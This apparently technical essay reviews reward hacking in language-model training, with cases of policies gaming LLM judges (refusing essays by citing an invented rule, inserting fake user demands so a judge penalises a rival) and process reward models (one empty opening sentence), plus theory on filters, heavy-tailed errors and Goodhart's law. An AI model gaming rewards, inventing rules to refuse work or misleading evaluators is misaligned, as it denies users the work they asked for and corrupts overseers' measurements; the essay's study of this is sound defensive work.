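A gibberish filter should pass this output, since every sentence is grammatical and on topic, but a repetition filter might reject it. About 64% of the trigrams in the full printed response of about 375 words are distinct, counting each word as one token. A rule like the one Krishnan and Evans used, which penalises a response when more than 30% of its phrases are repeats, would probably flag it. But 67% of the trigrams in the earlier ten-row table were distinct, so a threshold strict enough to catch the refusal would come close to rejecting ordinary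 tables.

The trick doesn't seem to require much repetition either. The first 53 words contain the refusal, the false end marker and the favourable self-assessment, and none of their trigrams repeats. If the response stops at the end of the invented policy, its ratio is about 0.91. Liu and colleagues didn't report how the judge would score these shorter versions. If they also scored high, a repetition filter would only train the model to stop sooner.

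This exploit works against the goal because the user gets no essay and is told about a rule that doesn't exist. An ordinary refusal detector would catch it, and so would anyone who read a few responses. The danger is greatest when developers rely on automatic scores and nobody reads the outputs.

### The same policy on a public benchmark

Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The opponent was Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 250 creative-writing prompts and o3-mini on the 500 hard prompts, which include software engineering and mathematics problems. A score of 50% means the model did as well as the opponent.

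They also trained a second Llama-3.1-8B policy with a pairwise reasoning judge, which picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each one. Each response's reward was the share of the other responses to the same prompt that it beat. The table gives scores after the benchmark's adjustment for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
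| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The paper doesn't list the original Llama-3.1-8B, but the model in the last row offers a comparison, because it comes from the same family and is almost nine times as large. Both trained policies beat it by a wide margin. Without the style adjustment, the pairwise policy scored even higher, at 99.2% and 97.2%, and ranked first on both sets of prompts.

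Liu and colleagues attribute these results to tricks, and the pairwise policy's trick differs from the refusal. In one example in the paper, the user asks for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy writes one, then adds its own version of the request, with new demands for two particular headings and the final word "done". It then gives an answer that meets these demands. GPT-4.1 treated the invented demands as the user's and marked o3-mini down for not meeting them.

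A repetition filter would very likely flag this output. The printed version leaves out some repetitive parts, yet still states the invented demands five times and contains dozens of lines such as "END OF FILE". The output is also closer to the goal than the refusal is, because the user does get a script, although it probably wouldn't run, since it calls a "screenshot" function that the MoviePy video library doesn't provide. The trick itself is only weakly related to the goal, because it could also accompany a working script. But it harms the comparison, because the judge penalises the other model for not doing something nobody asked for.

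The tricks transferred unevenly. The refusing policy scored 39.1% on hard prompts, below its opponent, and the policies trained from the two Qwen models didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025, so newer judges may reject these responses.

### Whether the gold-standard judge measures the intended goal

Training with the reasoning judges met the experiment's stated objective, a high score from the gold-standard judge, but it failed if the goal is a response that does what the user asked. The gold-standard scores can't distinguish these outcomes. The 2022 experiments had the same limitation in principle, but here Liu and colleagues found outputs that both judges wrongly scored highly.

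It is less clear why the reasoning judges led to this result. They may have copied the gold-standard judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. A judge that has learned to reason about whether a policy allows a request, as gpt-oss-120b does in the printed example, may also have learned to treat a policy in the response as genuine. The low scores after training without the imitation stage fit this explanation.

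The other explanation is that the reasoning judges were harder to fool. If they rejected the simple tricks that worked on ordinary judges, the search would have had to continue until it found one that also fooled stronger models. The slow start and sudden rise in the gold-standard scores fit this explanation. So does the success against GPT-4.1, since the training judges had no access to its reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

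The final scores are poor evidence that reasoning judges produce more helpful policies. Liu and colleagues had no human ratings, so people might prefer a policy from the middle of training, or one trained with an ordinary judge, to the policy that refuses to write essays. People could settle this by rating a few hundred responses from different stages of training. A simpler check would be to count how many responses attempt the task.

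### Step-by-step scores for wrong solutions

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Developers hope this makes it harder for a policy to earn reward with bad reasoning. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers a program can check.

A 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained against two process reward models. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was its lowest score for any step.

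| Reward model | Reward after training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | above 0.8, from about 0.1 | at most 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7B | 1.0, within 100 steps | 0% |

The gap between reward and accuracy is large, but the reward models may not have caused the low accuracy. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one solved problem. The policy was small for such hard problems and might not have improved even with a perfect reward. Tiwari and colleagues did no comparison run with correct answers as the reward. The experiment therefore shows that the reward models gave high scores to wrong solutions, but not that they prevented the policy from learning to solve the problems.

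### How much of the gain came from style

To find out what Skywork was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. If the reward came from the reasoning, the scores should have stayed the same.

The original policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average. Training raised the average to 0.641, and rewording the solutions lowered it to 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style.

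The remaining 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, because rewording leaves the length, the order of the steps and the choice of method mostly unchanged, and a policy can exploit any of these. Accuracy stayed near zero in training, so at least some of this share probably reflects other features that the reward model wrongly scores as progress.

The 43% is also somewhat uncertain, because Tiwari and colleagues don't report how rewording affects the scores of the original policy's solutions. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rewording lowered the scores given by a larger Skywork model by 0.02 on average. If the same drop applied here, the share due to style would be about 38%.

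After training, rewording lowered the reward by 0.169 points, although the separate test had suggested that wording hardly affected it. From that test alone, a developer might have concluded that the reward model was immune to stylistic exploits. The two tests used Skywork models of different sizes, so they aren't strictly comparable, but we would expect such a difference if training had found phrasings that rarely occur in ordinary solutions.

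Tiwari and colleagues describe the Skywork policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed, without printing any. If the description is right, neither a repetition filter nor a gibberish filter would flag much. A correct proof could use the same phrases, so the stylistic part of the exploit is only weakly related to the goal. A stronger policy might therefore learn both the style and the mathematics, and its users might not mind the style. But a policy that can't solve the problems learns only the style, which makes its wrong answers more convincing.

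### A sentence with no mistakes in it

The policy trained against Qwen's reward model ended up giving the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The response scored high because the reward model looks for wrong steps, and this sentence doesn't contain any. This differs from the case of some LLM judges, which accepted almost the same sentence as a correct answer.

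The rule for combining the scores makes the problem worse. The reward for a solution with n steps is

R = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ),

where rᵢ depends only on the problem and the steps up to i. Adding a step can therefore lower the reward or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Suppose a policy writes eight steps, with seven scores of 0.97 and one of 0.60. Its reward is 0.60, even if the final answer is correct. A policy that writes only a harmless first sentence with a score of 0.99 gets 0.99. The best strategy is to stop before saying anything that might be wrong.

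The same rule seemed to protect the Qwen reward model in another test. Tiwari and colleagues used the reward models' gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Such a string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, but lowered Qwen's from 0.658 to 0.437. They suggest that raising one step's score lowered the scores of others. Although this attack used the most information about the model, it failed against Qwen, while ordinary training raised Qwen's scores within 100 training steps by removing solution steps instead of adding text.

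As with the openers that fooled LLM judges, neither filter would flag this sentence, but a minimum length or a check for identical responses would. The response contains no mathematics, so the exploit is unrelated to the goal. The policy could follow the sentence with a correct solution, but the reward favors stopping there.

### A reward model that favoured apologies

Whether an output meets the goal can also depend on how far the policy takes an exploit. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) briefly describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to score responses containing apologies highly. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed. They don't report how often it apologised or print a legible response, so the example can't show how common the problem is.

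A single apology in a response would not trigger the repetition filter or the gibberish filter. If a full answer follows, the exploit is only weakly related to the goal and does little more than make the user read an extra sentence. It becomes harmful, much like the refusals, when the policy apologises instead of answering. The repetition filter would catch this only if the policy apologised many times in the same words.

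Huang and colleagues propose updating the reward model during training and giving it access to the policy's internal activations, which do seem to contain useful information. They sorted responses by hand into exploits and normal answers, then compared the activations for pairs of responses. The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploits, 0.75 between two normal answers and only 0.45 between an exploit and a normal answer. A detector based on activations might therefore catch exploits that look normal to a text filter.

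However, the update could strengthen the reward model's preference for apologies. For each prompt, it trains the reward model to prefer the response it scored highest over the one it scored lowest, even if the top response scored highest because it contained an apology. Policies trained with the method did better on benchmarks with LLM judges, and the updated reward model agreed with held-out preference labels more often, but Huang and colleagues don't report whether the apologies stopped.

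## Why a filter can leave exploits unrelated to the goal

Some simple probability explains why fluent exploits can survive a filter, and how much protection the filter still gives. Write the score of an output as

S = V + E,

where V is the output's value, meaning how well it serves the intended goal, and E is the classifier's error. The equation itself assumes nothing, because one can define E as the difference between score and value. What matters is how often large errors occur, and whether they occur more often in good outputs or in useless ones. A search for high scores selects for a high sum, which can come from a high V or a high E.

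### When a high score says nothing about value

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens to value in one extreme case, where the error is heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, the probability that the error E exceeds x might be 1/x², so an error twice as large is only four times as rare.

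The theorem concerns the outputs that score at least t, as t grows. It has four assumptions:

- V and E are independent, so knowing an output's value says nothing about its error;
- V has a finite average;
- E is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed;
- very high values are sufficiently rarer than very large errors.

Under these assumptions,

average(V | S ≥ t) → average(V).

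The highest-scoring outputs are then worth no more, on average, than outputs picked at random from the original policy.

Suppose, for example, that half of all outputs are good (V = 1) and the rest are bad (V = 0). To score at least t, a good output needs an error of at least t − 1, and a bad one needs an error of at least t. With the 1/x² tail, the probabilities of these errors are 1/(t − 1)² and 1/t², and their ratio approaches 1 as t grows. The table gives the share of good outputs among those that score at least t, for three kinds of error.

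| Probability of an error above x | t = 3 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x² (heavy tail) | 69% | 61% | 55% |
| e^(−x) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Standard normal | 94% | 99% | above 99.9% |

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same three patterns hold whenever value is bounded and independent of the error. As selection gets stronger, value rises to its maximum if the errors are normal, levels off above the average if they have exponential tails, and returns to the average if they have heavy tails.

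A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the policy raises the probability of errors above 10,000 from 1 in 100 million, as the 1/x² tail implies, to 1 in 1,000. Its average score rises by about 20 points with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats, while its average value stays the same. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy tails, for any average score, some policy reaches it with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but they didn't prove that training would find such a policy.

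They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models and found mostly light ones. One of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 chatbot responses, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found little to exploit. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Sampling can also miss the highest scores, as the later gibberish experiment showed with another reward model, though high-scoring gibberish can exist without making the errors heavy-tailed under an ordinary policy.

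### The same limit inside a filtered pool

The theorem holds for any collection of outputs, including those that a filter accepts. If its assumptions hold within the accepted outputs, then

average(V | S ≥ t, accepted) → average(V | accepted).

Suppose 20% of outputs are gibberish with a value of 0, and the rest have an average value of 0.6. Without a filter, the value of the highest-scoring outputs tends to 0.48, and with a perfect gibberish filter it tends to 0.60. The filter removes the gibberish, but very high scores still don't distinguish better outputs from worse ones among those it accepts. If only 0.1% of outputs were gibberish, the filter would raise the limit by just 0.0006.

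The filter could also change the distribution of errors, but not if it rejects outputs only for their low value and value is independent of error. In that case, even a perfect detector of worthless text would leave the heavy tail of errors in place.

A filter helps much more when the classifier's largest errors occur mainly in gibberish, a case that violates the independence assumption. Removing the gibberish then removes the tail of the error distribution. If the remaining errors are normally distributed and unrelated to value, high scores become informative again. A developer therefore needs to know where the classifier makes its largest errors, as well as how much gibberish the policy writes.

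Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, provide a way to estimate the difference. They treat best-of-n as a race between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with averages μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the incorrect answers catch up at roughly

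n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

This applies when correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more.

Suppose correct answers score 2 points higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones. Then n* is about 3,000. A filter that removed 90% of the incorrect answers at random would raise n* to about 1.6 million, according to a version of the formula that counts the two kinds of answer separately. A filter that reduced the incorrect answers' standard deviation to 1.25, without changing their average, would raise n* to about 80 trillion. These are rough approximations, but they suggest that removing the highest-scoring incorrect answers matters more than removing a large number of them.

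Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. Searching through more responses can therefore do harm even if the reward model is right on average.

### Light-tailed errors that depend on value

Even when errors have light tails, selecting for high scores can fail to raise value if the errors depend on value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value has a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other outputs are scored without error. The highest scores then go almost entirely to outputs in that middle range with large positive errors, and the average value of the selected outputs returns to 0. Kwa and colleagues suspect that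 this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold scores fell under optimisation.

Selecting the highest-scoring outputs can also give a worse result than average. Gui and colleagues proved that when the score's errors are normally distributed and vary most at one level of true value, extreme selection leads to that level. So if a classifier's errors vary most on the worst outputs, extreme selection picks the worst outputs. In one of their simulations, more search did harm even though the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

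El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They attribute the difference to the tail of the error distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and describes a case where large errors coincide with low goal values. In that case, a lighter error tail makes the goal value fall faster, so the tail alone does not determine the outcome.

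### An example with 100,000 candidates

In an invented pool of 100,000 candidate outputs, 900 are gibberish and 100 are fluent exploits. All 1,000 score higher than every good answer, and a perfect gibberish filter removes the 900 without touching anything else. Best-of-n picks an exploit whenever its sample contains one. If exploits make up a share δ of the pool, this happens with probability

1 − (1 − δ)^n.

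The filter reduces δ from 1% to about 0.1%.

| Candidates searched | Exploit chosen, no filter | Exploit chosen, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | 64% |
| 10,000 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

With ten candidates, the filter makes a real difference. With 1,000, the result is about as bad as with 100 and no filter. Removing 90% of the exploits allows roughly ten times as much search at the same risk, and removing 99% would allow about a hundred times as much. The exploits that pass the filter are all fluent, so they are also harder to notice.

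Reinforcement learning can use up this advantage quickly. A policy that draws 64 outputs per training step from this pool would first sample an exploit after about 2 steps without the filter and about 16 steps with it.

The tenfold figure depends on every exploit outscoring every good answer. In the example with normally distributed scores, removing 90% of the incorrect answers at random allowed about 500 times as much search, because many of them were unlikely to outscore the good answers. If the filter removed only answers that scored low anyway, the result would barely change.

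### A high correlation that optimisation destroys

A filter can also make a reward look more trustworthy than it is under heavy optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, which represents the behaviour the designers had in mind or the data they used to build the reward. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference policy.

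In one example, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic, and the reward is the average speed of all vehicles. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the optimised cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while the cars on the ramps stayed stuck. The correlation between speed and journey time came from ordinary driving, in which cars almost never block on-ramps.

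The definition excludes rewards that were never related to the goal. Because it also sets a threshold for failure, a policy can exploit the reward often without counting as reward hacking, provided it still does better overall than the reference policy. The robot that opened the wrong drawer more often is an example if the true reward is task success, because its success rate also rose.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a guarantee for a policy that stays close enough to the reference policy. Let ΔV be its gain in true reward and ΔS its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let r be the correlation. Then

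ΔV ≥ (1/r) × [ΔS − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence, like KL, measures how far the policy has moved, but it grows much more when rare outputs become common. In the heavy-tailed example, the change with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100.

With a few assumptions, the guarantee also shows what the filter does for the pool of 100,000. Suppose the values of the 99,000 ordinary answers follow a standard normal distribution, and each answer's score equals its value. Suppose also that every exploit has a value of −2 and a score of 5, which practically no ordinary answer reaches.

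| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and value | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Guaranteed gain from writing only the top-scoring tenth, in standard deviations | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| Average value if the policy writes only exploits | −2 | −2 |

The filter makes an almost useless guarantee useful under mild optimisation, but it makes no difference for a policy that pursues the highest score without limit. A developer who saw the correlation of 0.98 might still have concluded that the reward was safe.

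In an experiment with chat responses, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2. The score was 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a χ² penalty, a difference that was small compared with the variation between runs.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends replacing the KL penalty, in this case with a Rényi divergence, which at order 2 equals log(1 + χ²). The replacement limits how far heavy-tailed errors can inflate the average score, but it doesn't ensure that the selected outputs have value.

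### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, described a similar problem with prohibitions before these filters existed. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI, considers a system that searches for the best way to satisfy some criterion. Its developers dislike the result, X, and add a penalty for it. The next-best option may then be X′, the option most similar to X that avoids the penalty.

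The entry's main example is an imagined AI whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so its programmers penalise that. It then turns to cocaine, to drugs that nobody has listed, and to paying people to administer heroin. Each penalty stops the behaviour it describes but doesn't change the goal that made heroin attractive.

Arbital gives three preconditions for a system to replace a blocked option with a similar one. The system must be searching among options, and a similar option must be able to satisfy the same criterion. The options must be too varied for anyone to describe all the relevant ones near the blocked option. The system must also lack a complete specification of what people value. Open-ended text usually meets all three conditions. Noughts and crosses fails the second, because one can check every square.

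The argument doesn't require the imagined AI's understanding of the world or its ability to plan ahead. In the film-review example, a ban on repeated trigrams led to a different arrangement of "wonderful" and "moving", which any simple search for a high score would have found. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring output left after filtering, without favouring outputs similar to those removed, and the fluent exploits in the pool of 100,000 need not resemble the gibberish. Similarity matters more in reinforcement learning, because the policy usually changes in small steps and can reach a nearby exploit more easily.

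In a comment on the entry, a reader named Paul doubted that anyone would build a system that maximises some objective and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because this looked "totally doomed". His doubt was mistaken, since developers have built rewards much like this for language models, including the stacked penalties for social media posts. Some of those rewards were useful for limited training, so "totally doomed" is too strong for a short run with a weak policy.

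Arbital recommends whitelisting, which means confining the system to options that people have approved instead of banning the bad ones. For a mathematics problem, a developer could accept only answers that a program can verify. An essay is harder because the developer would need a description of what makes an essay good, which the classifier was supposed to provide. Laidlaw and colleagues make the related point that constraints in general move the difficulty from specifying the reward to specifying the constraints.

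### If the errors are bounded

The theorem about heavy tails assumes that errors can be arbitrarily large, which isn't true of real classifiers. A model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its largest error is finite. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, but regard errors as effectively heavy-tailed if they get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range that occurs.

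A small bound on the classifier's errors limits how much value search can lose. Suppose the classifier never overrates or underrates an output by more than c. The output with the highest score then has a value at most 2c below the best available, because the classifier can overrate it by at most c and underrate the best output by at most c. If values range from 0 to 1 and c is 0.05, even unlimited search finds an output at most 0.1 below the best. If c is 1, as it can be for a judge that outputs only 0 or 1, the bound is 2, which rules nothing out because no two values differ by more than 1.

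*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states that maximising the reward can lead to reward hacking if a bad output scores higher than the best output. If a bad output scores below the best output but above the policy's current average, training can still stall near it for a while.

A developer can also impose a bound by capping the scores. Suppose all scores above 2 count as 2 in the filtered pool of 100,000, and the search breaks ties at random. About 2,250 ordinary answers then tie with the 100 exploits, so even an unlimited search picks an exploit only 4% of the time, and the selected outputs have an average value of 2.2. Without the gibberish filter, the same cap would give 31% exploits and an average value of 1.0. A filter can therefore protect value even under unlimited search if something else keeps the remaining exploits from outscoring the best ordinary answers.

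The developer must know roughly where good answers score to set the cap. Training must also not favor exploits over other outputs with the same score. A KL penalty helps by keeping tied outputs in their original proportions, but a policy trained without one could settle on whichever tied output is easiest to produce. Capping can also discard important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that would ignore very large losses if its reward were the same for them as for moderate ones.

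### If the search stops early

Real searches are finite, and many stop before they reach the exploits. Gui and colleagues tested this with existing collections of 32 responses per prompt and 65 combinations of task and learned reward model. Selecting from more responses rarely made the result worse, and every case where it did involved code. In another test, with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, one reward model failed when it was given only the answers, without the questions. Accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and was 6 percentage points lower at best-of-256.

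These results support ordinary best-of-n with modest budgets, but they say little about larger ones. Gui and colleagues proved that a flaw confined to the top share δ of scores can change the average value by at most

(highest value − lowest value) × (1 − (1 − δ)^n),

which contains the same expression as the table for the 100,000 candidates. A flaw in the top 0.1% therefore has little effect until n is in the hundreds. A developer who tests 32 responses per prompt and then searches 10,000 has not tested the part of the distribution that determines the result.

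To know when to stop searching, a developer needs an estimate of n*, the number of candidates beyond which further search does harm. Yano and colleagues propose a way to estimate it without correctness labels. After generating at least 32 candidates, their method fits two normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher average as the correct answers, and estimates n*. With a reward model especially prone to this failure, the method saved computation and improved accuracy on problems where further search did harm. It brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising with more search.

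The method depends on correct answers having the higher average score. If a fluent exploit were common enough to form its own high-scoring group, it could be mistaken for the correct answers. A sufficiently rare exploit would be missing from the fit until the search had already found it. A stopping rule based on checked outcomes avoids the first problem but requires someone to check them.

### If developers keep filtering and retraining

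Developers can repeat the repair when new exploits appear. If each round removes 90% of the remaining exploits, developers can search ten times as many candidates at the same risk. To keep the chance of choosing an exploit at about 1% in a search of 1,000 candidates, exploits must make up no more than about 1 in 100,000 candidates. If they start at 1% of candidates, reaching that level takes three rounds. A search of a million candidates would take six.

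Each round also needs examples of the remaining exploits. When exploits make up 1% of outputs, a developer needs about 10,000 random outputs to collect 100 of them. When they make up 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 10 million. An adversarial search finds them faster, but may miss exploits that a different search would find. A person or program must also recognise them as exploits, which gets harder once the obviously useless outputs are gone.

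Each round may remove a different share. Some repairs generalise, like the retraining that stopped a judge from accepting most empty responses, while others are narrow or create new errors. False alarms also add up. If six filters each wrongly reject a different 2% of good answers, together they reject 12%.

Repeating this process can therefore keep exploits rare enough for a given amount of search, provided the developers' search for exploits keeps pace with the policy's. If they train ten times longer or switch to a stronger policy, the earlier tests no longer show that exploits are rare enough.
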